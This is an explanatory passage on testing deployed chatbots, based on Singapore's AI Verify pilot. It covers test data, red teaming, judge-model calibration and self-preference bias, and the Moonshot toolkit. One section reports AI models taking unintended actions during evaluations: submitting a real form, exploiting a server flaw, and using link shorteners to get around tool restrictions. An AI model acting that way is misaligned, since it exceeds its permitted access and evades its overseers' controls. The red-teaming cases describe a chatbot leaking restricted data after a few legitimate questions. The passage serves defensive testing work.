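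This comes to about three risks per application. Deployers rated some other risks as high priority but didn't have time to test them. The Starter Kit has no separate heading for the second row, although IMDA's definition of undesirable content includes breaches of company policy. A bank that worked only from the five headings could easily overlook its own rules on investment advice.

Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, used tens or even hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. The teams spent so long deciding what to test, and how, that they had little time left to run the tests.

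Thirteen of the 17 projects had trouble finding or generating relevant test data, by far the most common problem. Five had trouble with the connection to the application or its speed, five with confidentiality, privacy or security, and four with getting enough of the experts' time. A company planning its own testing should therefore budget for writing test cases rather than assume that a suitable set already exists.

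The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the test results, because they wanted to learn how companies design and run tests. Its report is therefore good evidence about the choices companies make under time pressure, but it can't show how well the 17 applications performed or whether the chosen tests caught the failures that users later encountered.

### What the successor programme has published

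By May 2026, the permanent programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This total probably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group had 13. The same month, Singapore announced a scheme to accredit testing firms.

Results are confidential by default. In its overview for applicants, the AI Verify Foundation asks participants to publish their risks, methods, difficulties and hours spent, but not what the tests found. Some have published their main findings anyway.

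City Developments, a property company, has a chatbot that its managers use to look up business figures. Each manager may see only some kinds of data. The tester, Knovel Engineering, tried seven accounts against four areas of data, and the project used about 1,000 interactions in all. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study, the chatbot generally refused direct requests for restricted data, even late in a long conversation. It also refused an indirect request at the start of a conversation, but complied when Knovel made the same request after several legitimate questions.

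The chatbot also gave inconsistent figures when the same question was worded differently. It put the average time left on a property's leases at 0.02 years in one answer and 0.0177 years in another. It replied "unknown" to some other questions even though the database held the answer.

City Developments fixed these faults, and Knovel tested the chatbot again. The fixes worked, but the chatbot, which had previously explained how it reached its answers, now refused to do so. Knovel spent about 240 hours on the two rounds and City Developments about 50. The AI Verify Foundation reports a similar problem with a voicebot that plays the patient for medical students, where fixing one issue occasionally caused a fault elsewhere.

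The invented company's 200 refund questions could not have revealed the leak at City Developments, because each question starts a new conversation. The test set should also include some longer conversations. After a fix, the company should rerun the whole set, including the questions the chatbot passed the first time.

In another case, AIDX tested a chatbot that offers emotional support to children and teenagers in Singapore. The chatbot's conversations have four stages: getting to know the user, a questionnaire, an assessment and, if necessary, a crisis response. AIDX chose different risks for each stage. It checked facts in the opening conversation and the crisis response, but not in the two middle stages, which mostly follow set questions and leave little to verify. AIDX used 1,070 standard prompts, including some that tried to extract private data, and also turned realistic messages supplied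 by the chatbot's makers into attacks. According to the AI Verify Foundation, AIDX spent about 20 days on the project, with half of that time spent understanding the chatbot and the relevant regulations and three days running the tests.

### Where test cases come from

Testers in the pilot drew on several sources of test cases, and many used more than one. In the AI Verify Foundation's chart, simulations come first with 10 applications, followed by data specific to the application with 9 and red teaming with 7. A final bar, with 5, has the wrong label but presumably stands for public benchmarks. (The foundation's summary contradicts the chart slightly, since it puts application-specific data first.) Those data can be past records or synthetic cases, which have different weaknesses:

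| Source | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | General risks, such as hateful content, and comparison with other systems | The company's own rules and facts |
| Past records | The way real customers write | New products and policies, and customers who never got in touch |
| Synthetic cases | Covering every document quickly | Anything the documents leave out or get wrong |
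| Simulated users | Faults that develop over a conversation | Behaviour that nobody thought to simulate |
| Red teaming | Deliberate misuse and unexpected weaknesses | How often ordinary customers get a bad answer |

A public benchmark is a ready-made set of prompts, usually with expected answers or grading criteria. It would not cover the invented company's 30-day refund period. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks but none for bias in decision making or data leakage, because what counts as unfair or sensitive depends too much on the application.

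Past records are useful because real people wrote them. The invented company could use old chat logs and emails after removing personal details. However, such records seldom come with correct answers. Changi General Hospital had plenty of patient records for testing a tool that summarises medical reports, but experts still had to annotate them. Answers in old records can also be out of date. A customer-service email from before the company changed its refund period would put the wrong refund rule in the test set.

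A language model can write synthetic test cases by drawing questions and expected answers from the company's documents. Verify AI did this for a public road-safety chatbot. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), the deployer's concerns included advice that contradicts the official road rules and conflicting answers to identical questions. Questions written from the rules are well suited to finding the contradictions, but testers can find conflicting answers only by asking the same question repeatedly.

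Testers can also make new cases by adding errors to existing ones or removing information from them. For Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries, then removed some values and inserted numerical and logical errors. The invented company could do the same with misspelt words, missing dates and bills with wrong totals.

Simulated users are language models that play customers and continue the conversation based on the chatbot's replies. The company has to decide what these customers are like. If they are all polite and know the dates of their bills, the simulation will be too easy.

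In red teaming, people or software look for weaknesses and change their approach as they go. The results depend heavily on who takes part. In late 2024, IMDA and its partners asked experts from nine Asian countries to probe language models for cultural bias in their own languages. The experts found bias in the answers to both everyday and hostile requests, and gender bias was the most common kind. A team of English-speaking engineers would probably have missed much of this.

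Fourtitude's project combined the deployer's knowledge of what would offend Malaysian customers with automated testing by AIDX. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) describes how Fourtitude supplied starting prompts on cultural, racial, religious and general safety topics. AIDX then applied ten attack methods to them, including goal hijacking, an attempt to divert a chatbot from its task.

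### How many cases to write

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with a larger number of unusual cases where the risk is higher. It offers these figures as good practice and says no single number is right for every test. It also suggests trying a small sample first, which can expose an obvious fault before the team writes the full set.

The invented company has 200 refund questions, which is enough for a wide topic. But only 20 of them come from customers with disputed bills. Those questions have a different correct response, which makes them a separate, narrow topic, so the company should write at least 10 more. If it wants a separate score for each of its two languages, it needs at least 30 disputed-bill questions in each. Even then, a set of this size will usually miss failures that happen once in several thousand conversations.

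The variety of questions in the test set matters as much as the number. Two hundred rewordings of "Can I get a refund?" would test little more than one question. IMDA recommends mixing direct and indirect questions, easy and difficult ones, and novice and experienced users. The set should also include questions the chatbot ought to decline, such as a request for legal advice about a divorce.

### Two tests of one airport chatbot

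Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about subjects such as check-in, transit, shops and transport. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how two firms tested it in very different ways during the pilot.

PRISM Eval, a French firm, attacked the model with software that wrote a hostile prompt, analyzed the reply and used the result to write a better prompt. The software sent about 27,000 prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and social engineering (manipulating people into doing something harmful). A judge model scored each reply from −2 (a complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The software also reported the average number of steps needed to get a harmful reply.

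This figure was hard to interpret, because nobody has established how many steps a public chatbot should withstand. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with language models on its own leaderboard, but those models had none of AskMax's filters or retrieval. The software was also designed mainly for testing models, and the foundation concluded that future tests of complete chatbots would need more attacks suited to the application.

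Guardrails AI, an American firm, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic, based on the airport's own documents and invented profiles of ordinary travellers, and checked the replies for false information, toxic language and needless refusals. Its staff then reviewed a sample of the automatic judgements. Partway through, the testers noticed recurring patterns and changed their priorities, which would have been harder with a fixed list of questions.

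The two tests cover different risks, so PRISM Eval's far larger total does not make its test more thorough. Its 27,000 prompts were not designed to show whether AskMax sends travellers to the wrong terminal, because factual accuracy was outside the scope. The simulated travellers would not have shown what a determined attacker could achieve. An airport with money for only one test would have to decide which failure worries it more. The invented company rated inaccuracy highest, so the simulation would be the better choice for it.

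The simulation can't catch outdated documents, though, because Guardrails AI used the airport's documents both to write the conversations and to check the replies for false information. A reply that repeats an outdated document will pass. This kind of test might never have caught the invented company's old refund page. Someone who knows the current policy has to check the documents.

The attack test took about 50 hours of the airport staff's time and 50 of PRISM Eval's. The chatbot's developer also needed about a week to connect the two systems. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform during the pilot, and the team had to rewrite its scripts to finish the remaining categories.

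### Isolating agents during tests

Both firms tested copies of AskMax, so the live service didn't have to handle thousands of hostile or simulated messages. A separate copy is much more important for an agent. Suppose the invented company lets its chatbot issue refunds and then tests whether a dishonest customer can talk it into paying €400. If the chatbot fails while connected to the live billing software, the company loses the money.

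The test therefore needs an isolated environment, meaning a copy of the application and everything it can act on, with no connection to the real systems. For the invented company, this is a copy of the billing software with made-up customers and passwords that work nowhere else. The company also has to reset the copy after each test so that a refund in one test doesn't change the customer's balance in the next.

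AI developers have had trouble with this themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models took actions nobody had intended, some on US government websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

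In a fourth type of case, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A rule inside the agent's own tools is therefore weak protection. It's safer to block the connection in the network, where the agent can't change it, and to allow access only to the copies.

Someone also has to check that the block works. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that some of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. To avoid the same mistake, the invented company should agree in writing with its outside testers on who closes the connection, and have someone try to reach an outside website from the test environment before the first test.

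Isolation makes tests less realistic, so the company has to keep the copy close to the original. If the real billing software rejects refunds above €100 and the copy doesn't, the €400 test will show a loss that couldn't happen. It is worse if only the copy has the limit, because the chatbot will pass the test and can still pay out €400 after release.

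## Grading a model's answers automatically

If the invented company asks its chatbot each of its 200 refund questions three times, to see whether the answers stay consistent, it gets 600 replies. A person grading one reply a minute would need ten hours, and the company wants to repeat the test after every change to the chatbot. Software therefore has to do most of the grading, and the company has to find out how often the software is wrong.

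### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is an exact rule in ordinary code. IMDA recommends rules where a correct output can take only a few forms, such as a multiple-choice letter or a fixed refusal. If the invented chatbot must answer every question about divorce law with the same prepared sentence, a program can compare the reply with that sentence. Rules need almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same reply. They fail when the wording can vary, as it does in refund answers. A program that searched for "30 days" would accept "Your money will arrive in 30 days", which doesn't give the deadline.

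Word-overlap scores take just as little computation and are a little more flexible. One of them, F1, combines the share of the reply's words that appear in the expected answer with the share of the expected answer's words that appear in the reply. If the expected answer is "You have 30 days from the date of the bill", the wrong reply "You have 60 days from the date of the bill" shares nine of its ten words and scores 90%, while the correct reply "Refund requests close thirty days after billing" shares only the word "days" and scores 12%. Overlap scores make more sense where the wording itself matters. The developers of GPT-Legal, a tool that summarises Singapore court judgments, used an overlap score called ROUGE to check whether its summaries kept to legal phrasing, and checked the facts by other means.

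Similarity scores instead measure how close two texts are in meaning. Software turns both texts into embeddings, as PwC did with Standard Chartered's emails, and compares them. Paraphrases usually score as similar, but IMDA warns that the scores take more resources to produce and are harder to interpret. They are also a poor way to catch a wrong detail. The 30-day and 60-day sentences differ by one number, so their embeddings are likely to be close. The scores are more useful for comparing whole texts, for example to find answers to the same question that differ enough for someone to read both.

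A small trained classifier is a model that developers have fine-tuned to recognise one quality, such as toxic language. Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source testing toolkit, grades one set of safety prompts with LlamaGuard-2-8B, a classifier that missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives. Classifiers cost little to run and are more consistent than general-purpose judge models. But somebody has to collect labelled examples to train each classifier, and it may not work for any other purpose. The invented company could use a ready-made classifier to look for offensive replies. Training one on its refund rule would make little sense, since the rule might change next year.

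A judge model follows instructions in plain language, so it can handle questions that are too subtle for the other graders, such as whether a reply implies that the company will approve a refund. Nearly all the testers in Singapore's pilot used one. (The AI Verify Foundation counts 14 in its text and 13 in its table. For human review, it counts 13 in its text and 14 in its table.) Judge models are fairly cheap per answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports costs of about $0.001 to $0.015 per evaluation for two of the best set-ups it tested, so grading 600 replies would cost between $0.60 and $9. Paying people to write the judge's instructions and check its verdicts costs more. A judge model can also give different verdicts on the same reply in different runs.

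The company can combine several graders. For its refund rule, one program can check the logs to see whether the chatbot transferred customers with disputed bills, and another can search the replies for any number of days other than 30. The judge model then only has to check whether the reply gives the deadline clearly and whether it promises a refund.

### Splitting a long answer into claims

A single pass or fail is not very informative for a paragraph that is partly right. IMDA suggests breaking such answers into short claims, either by hand or with a language model, and grading each one. Suppose a customer asks the invented chatbot how refunds work. The company's expected answer contains eight facts, and the chatbot's reply makes five claims:

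| Claim in the reply | Correct? |
|---|---|
| She can ask for a refund within 30 days | Yes |
| The 30 days start on the date of the bill | Yes |
| She can use the form in the app | Yes |
| She needs the bill number | Yes |
| The refund will appear as a credit on her next bill | No, the company pays it into her bank account |

Two scores describe this reply:

precision = correct claims ÷ claims made = 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

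completeness = correct claims ÷ claims expected = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

The grader should count a claim towards completeness only if it matches one of the expected facts. Otherwise, a reply that added six true but irrelevant facts about roaming would score 10 ÷ 8, or 125%.

IMDA notes that a company may care more about precision in a question-answering application, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. The invented company's complaints staff were worried about customers who don't know what is missing and so wouldn't ask, which gives the company a reason to track completeness too.

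Splitting a reply into claims can introduce its own mistakes. In IMDA's example, a reply about wireless headphones becomes five claims. One is "You can get a refund for your wireless headphones", and another is that the customer must return them within 14 days. The original sentence made the return a condition of the refund, but the first claim omits that condition. A grader given only this claim might mark it correct or incorrect, so someone should read a sample of the splits before trusting the scores.

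A language model can also extract the facts from an answer without judging whether they are correct. When Resaro tested Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant, it used models to extract facts from the assistant's summaries, then compared those facts with the correct ones. The 400 test cases included 100 in Mandarin.

When there is no expected answer, the grader can compare each claim in a reply with the source documents. The score then depends on whether "faithful" means supported by the source or only not contradicted by it. If a reply makes ten claims, of which the refund policy supports seven, contradicts one and doesn't mention two, it scores 70% under the first meaning and 90% under the second. A billing chatbot needs the stricter meaning because customers will act on what it tells them, but the looser one might suit a tool that suggests advertising slogans. A company that buys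 a ready-made faithfulness score can find out which meaning it uses by testing it on a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

Completeness is harder to measure without an expected answer, because somebody has to decide which parts of the source matter. IMDA describes an automatic method for summaries in which software picks out key phrases from the source, such as names and places, and writes questions about them. A language model then tries to answer the questions using only the summary. A summary that copied the whole source would get a perfect score on both this test and faithfulness, so IMDA suggests also measuring the summary's length.

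These scores usually count every claim equally, so a colonoscopy summary with seven of its eight facts right scores 87.5%, even if the wrong one is the number of polyps (growths in the bowel). One solution is to list the essential facts in advance and fail any answer that gets one wrong, whatever its overall score. For the invented company, the list would include the 30-day period but not the form in the app.

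### Two scripted checks at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that writes such summaries from reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. Each summary gives eight key facts and recommends follow-up according to a US medical guideline. The hospital had been grading the summaries with a ready-made quality score from an open-source tool, but it wasn't sure that the score reflected what its experts would think. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how the consulting company SoftServe helped build an alternative:

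1. The hospital changed the application's instructions so that it put the eight facts into labelled fields that software can read.
2. Hospital staff and medical experts supplied the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports.
3. One script compared each fact from the application with the experts' version.
4. SoftServe wrote the guideline as a program. A second script ran the facts through it to find out which recommendation should follow from them.

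Neither comparison needs a judge model, and together they help locate a fault. If the facts are wrong, the application has misread the report. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, it has misapplied the guideline. Another script checked for contradictory facts, such as a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) that still gives a size for the largest one.

The results are confidential, but the foundation reports that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after extracting wrong facts. This can happen because the guideline uses several criteria, and different combinations can lead to the same advice. A grader that checked only the recommendation would have passed these cases, although the same misreading might change the advice for another patient.

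SoftServe's scripts also left out some unusual cases, and in others it was unclear how the recommendation followed from the guideline. The foundation doubts that 100 documents can capture the variety in real reports. It suggests that the application quote the source text for each fact so that a reviewer can check it immediately. The work took about 30 hours.

The invented company could copy this design, because its refund rule is also a short series of decisions. The chatbot would fill in three fields (whether the customer disputes the bill, the date of the bill, and the refund deadline), and a script would add 30 days to the bill's date and compare the result with the deadline. However, the customer reads a sentence that might not match the fields, so the company would still need to compare some replies with their fields. The hospital's test had the same weakness, since the application originally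 produced a paragraph and SoftServe graded the fields.

### Comparing a judge model with people

The only way to find out how well a judge model works is to have people grade some of the same replies, which is called calibration. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report, Shahul E.S. of the testing software company Ragas advises that reviewers give a reason with each grade. The reasons can help improve the judge's instructions.

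Suppose the invented company's staff grade 250 replies about refunds. They include many wrong ones to test how well the judge model detects them. The judge "flags" a reply when it classifies it as breaking the rule.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff say it is wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Staff say it is acceptable | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The judge and the staff agree on 234 of the 250 replies, or 93.6%. This sounds impressive, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 200 of them, or 80%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

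kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The staff mark 20% of the replies as wrong and the judge flags 18.4%, so they would agree on about 69% by chance. Kappa is therefore about 0.79, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Neither number shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, so the company also needs to measure sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of wrong replies that the judge flags, here 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80, so it misses one in five. Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes, here 194 ÷ 200 = 0.97, so it wrongly flags only 3% of them.

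A judge model can't be expected to match everyone, because people also disagree with each other. In medicine, *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that an automated judge agreed with clinicians about as well as physician reviewers did.

### Correcting the failure rate

Suppose the judge now grades 1,000 new replies and flags 60. It would be natural to report that 6% of the replies are wrong, but the 60 flags include some good replies and leave out some bad ones. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate has two parts:

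flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the wrong replies that the judge catches, and the second is the good replies that it flags by mistake. Rearranging gives the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. For the invented company, it gives:

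(0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 3.9%

About 39 of the 1,000 replies are wrong. The judge flags about 31 of them and misses 8. It also flags about 29 acceptable replies, which means nearly half of its flags are false. Most replies are acceptable, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags.

For the same reason, the estimate is very sensitive to specificity. If specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the estimated true rate would be 0.01 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3%. Four more false flags among the 200 acceptable replies in the company's calibration set, ten instead of six, would thus cut the estimated failure rate by two-thirds. With a specificity of 0.93, the formula would give a negative rate, a sign that the company had measured the judge's errors badly or on the wrong kind of replies.

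Lee and colleagues also show how to calculate the margin of error, which for the invented company runs from 0% to about 7%. To narrow it, the company should label more acceptable replies, because specificity causes most of the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels gives roughly six acceptable replies for every wrong one.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer review, applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of review points. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the two points in each pair, made by different reviewers, were similar. The correction used the model's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 pairs that people had labelled.

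If people have to label replies anyway, the company could skip the judge and have staff grade a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. None of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. A judge must be especially accurate when failures are rare. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that at a true failure rate of 4%, a judge must be right about 97% of the time on both wrong and acceptable replies.

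The invented company's judge isn't that good. If the company only wanted to measure its failure rate once, it would get a more precise answer by having staff grade 250 random replies. But it also wants to find individual failures and repeat the test after every change, and it can't ask staff for 250 new grades each time. The judge is useful if the company can calibrate it once and reuse that calibration.

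### When the judge's error rates change

Reusing the calibration assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new replies as on old ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when those rates differ. The paper compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on benchmark questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded a lead for Gemma.

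The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The correction formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This value was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a number as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies any error in the other figures.

Fiedler got better results from a different method, which needs human labels for each model separately. It starts with the accuracy people found in the labelled answers, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's scores on the full set and on the labelled part. The fraction shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference.

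These results come from two small models on one benchmark, and the biology questions were an unusually bad case. The judge was more reliable in mathematics, but the uncorrected scores of two almost equal models still differed by 4.6 points. So if the invented company replaces the chatbot's language model, it should have staff label some of the new model's replies before it compares the two versions. Fiedler also recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with the results, and making weaker claims when those rates are low.

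### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades because it tends to prefer its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. A model might rank its own answer first because it is the best, so the team compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

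All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. This happened with and without a list of grading criteria. Telling them which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Making criteria more objective reduces a judge model's preference for its own answers less than one might expect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that code can verify, such as whether an answer contains commas. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

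On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, though only two were clearly beyond chance. On programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but this reflected few mistakes, since it judged 97% of the criteria correctly. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, but some judges were stricter with their own answers than with others'. That benchmark had no verified answers, so the researchers used a majority vote of five models as their reference.

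PwC mentions this risk in the AI Verify Foundation's pilot report but says it had not seen the problem in its own assessments. But a tester could easily miss it, because it shows up only when several judges grade the same answers or when someone knows the right answers. The invented company should use a judge from a different developer than its chatbot's model, particularly when choosing between two suppliers.

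### Formatting, length and possible remedies

Soumik looked for other biases in five judge models from 2024 and 2025. He wrote pairs of answers that deserved a tie and measured how often a judge preferred one kind to the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the same kind.

| Difference between the answers | Scores of the five judges |
|---|---|
| Headings, bold type and lists, or plain text | 0.10 to 0.76 in favour of formatting |
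| Longer or shorter | From 0.44 for longer to 0.12 for shorter |
| Shown first or second | At most 0.04 |

The preference for formatting was the strongest. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. If the invented company told its chatbot to use more bullet points, its score might rise even if the answers didn't improve. The company can reduce this risk by removing the formatting before the judge grades the reply.

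Some judges preferred padded answers, but all five usually recognised when a shorter answer had lost something important. The order of the answers had only a tiny effect, which is encouraging because earlier studies had found a larger one. Order matters only when a judge compares two answers, so it doesn't affect the invented company's judge, which grades one at a time.

Soumik also tested nine remedies. The most successful of those he reports in detail gave the judge a list of criteria, asked it to reason step by step, and ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts differed, the comparison counted as a tie. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71%, the best result in the study, at about a fifteenth of the cost. For two of the other judges, the improvement was too small to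 distinguish from chance. Even the best combination disagreed with people on 29% of comparisons, so any company should do its own calibration before adopting it.

Another remedy is to use several judges and take a majority vote. Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different developers. The panel was at least as accurate as each of its members, and it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel of five also costs about five times as much as a single judge. More elaborate arrangements may not be worth the money. In the work on clinical summaries described by HealthManagement.org, having several models discuss each case did no better than using the best single judge.

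Pombal and colleagues found that disagreement within a panel of judges can help identify the criteria most prone to self-preference. The invented company could send a reply to a member of staff when its judges disagree, instead of letting the majority decide.

Before anyone changes the chatbot, staff should also read the 60 replies that the judge flagged, since nearly half of the flags are false. This takes about an hour. Finding the eight wrong replies that the judge missed is much harder, because they are among the 940 that it passed. Someone who read 100 of those 940 would, on average, find fewer than one wrong reply.

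## Open-source toolkits for running the tests

The invented company now has 200 refund questions, a rule for grading the replies and a judge model to apply it. It still needs software to send each question to the chatbot, pass the reply to the judge and save the result. It could write this software itself or use an open-source testing toolkit. Several organisations publish these toolkits, and anyone can use and modify them for free.

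Most toolkits have similar parts. A connector sends prompts to the application and collects the replies. Test sets supply the prompts, and prompt templates add standard wording, such as "Answer with A, B, C or D". Red-teaming modules generate hostile prompts, usually by rewording a starting request or by having a second language model continue the conversation. Graders label the replies, and a report gives the totals.

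### One run of Project Moonshot

IMDA launched Project Moonshot in 2024, and the AI Verify Foundation has developed it further. In the AI Verify Foundation's terms, a "recipe" combines a test set with a way of grading it, and a "cookbook" is a group of recipes. To test its refund answers, the invented company would take these steps:

1. A developer writes a connector to the test copy of the chatbot. Moonshot has ready-made connectors for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, but they would test the model without the company's documents and filters.
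2. The team saves its 200 questions as a dataset, in which each prompt has an expected reply.
3. The team writes a recipe, a short file that names the dataset and the grader, here the judge model with the refund rule. The recipe can also include a prompt template and a scale from A to E. The company leaves out the template because customers' messages should reach the chatbot unchanged. It leaves out the scale too, so Moonshot gives no letter grade.
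4. The team adds the recipe to a cookbook, perhaps with some ready-made safety tests, and starts the run from a web page or the command line.
5. Moonshot sends the prompts, grades the replies and saves everything in a JSON file, a structured text format that other programs can read. It can also produce a web page with charts.

Suppose the chart shows that 190 of the 200 replies passed, or 95%. The JSON file contains the ten failures, and seven of them are replies to customers with disputed bills. The chatbot had transferred these customers to staff, but the connector returned only the text of each reply, so the judge's input didn't include the transfer. Once the developer fixes the connector, the score rises to 98.5%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

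IMDA warns that a very low score may come from a faulty judge, so it advises companies to read the failures. Errors that raise the score are harder to notice. For example, if the connection to the chatbot failed during a test for hateful content, and the grader treated blank replies as harmless, the chatbot would score 100%. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of 57 testing tools and 19,638 issues raised about them on GitHub, notes that such errors can go undetected because the tools usually produce an average score instead of a pass or fail. Companies should therefore read some of the passes as well.

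### The ready-made tests

Moonshot has cookbooks for four of the Starter Kit's five risks. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists their contents:

| Risk | Tests | Prompts | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | MMLU, on 57 subjects including law and mathematics | 17,487 | Comparison with the correct choice |
| | Facts About Singapore | 276 | Comparison with the correct choice |
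| Undesirable content | AILuminate, nine categories of harm | 900 | Llama-Guard-2-8B |
| | Singapore Safety Questions | 59 | A Llama Guard model |
| | Real Toxicity Prompts | 198,884 | Toxicity classifier |
| Data leakage | AILuminate, privacy category | 100 | GPT-4o |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval, prompt injections | 251 | GPT-4o |
| Bias in decision making | None | | |

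The invented company rated inaccuracy as its most serious risk, but none of these tests contains a question about its refunds. The chatbot might even do badly on MMLU because it follows its instructions. If they limit it to discussing bills, it should decline a question about algebra, and the grader would mark that as wrong. IMDA makes a similar point about a public test for needless refusals.

IMDA says that the AILuminate privacy prompts used in the data leakage test don't directly test whether an application leaks data, though the answers may indicate a problem. To find out whether the chatbot would reveal another customer's bill, the company has to add made-up customers to the test copy and ask about them.

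Real Toxicity Prompts is so large that running it would take more than four days if the chatbot handles one prompt at a time and takes two seconds to answer each. Because the company rated offensive replies as unlikely, it could run a sample instead.

The most relevant ready-made test for the billing chatbot is probably AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The public version has 12 categories of harm with 100 prompts in each, and the full version has 24,000 prompts. Moonshot's undesirable content cookbook uses nine of the categories, including hate, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm, and its data leakage cookbook uses a tenth, privacy. One category, specialised advice, has equal numbers of financial, medical, legal and electoral questions. A reply fails if it gives such advice without a disclaimer. IMDA recommends the benchmark for harms in a "Western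 context" and has been preparing separate tests for Singapore and South-East Asia.

Moonshot pairs the nine categories with the classifier Llama-Guard-2-8B. The classifier runs on Together AI's servers, so the company needs an account there. If the company replaced the classifier with GPT-4o between two releases, the tested model's score could change even if every reply stayed the same, so the company should record which model graded the replies, and its version, with each result.

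### A version for release pipelines

Running Moonshot from a web page is fine for a first test, but someone has to remember to do it. Many companies have a release pipeline, software that builds, tests and publishes a new version of an application after each change. IMDA offers a separate version of Moonshot for these pipelines, called moonshot-cicd. It comes as a Docker image, a package containing the program and everything it needs to run. The command "moonshot run" starts any combination of tests and produces a JSON file.

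Suppose an employee of the invented company adds a sentence to the chatbot's system instructions. The pipeline builds a test copy, runs the refund questions and some of the safety prompts, and stores the JSON file as evidence. The company still has to specify which scores should stop the release.

IMDA describes this version as ready for general use, while the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* page still described the original as a beta in February 2026. The first tests in the pipeline version are for question-and-answer applications, so they suit the billing chatbot as long as it can't issue refunds. Compliance staff use a separate web application, Process Checks, to assess the company's practices against 11 governance principles.

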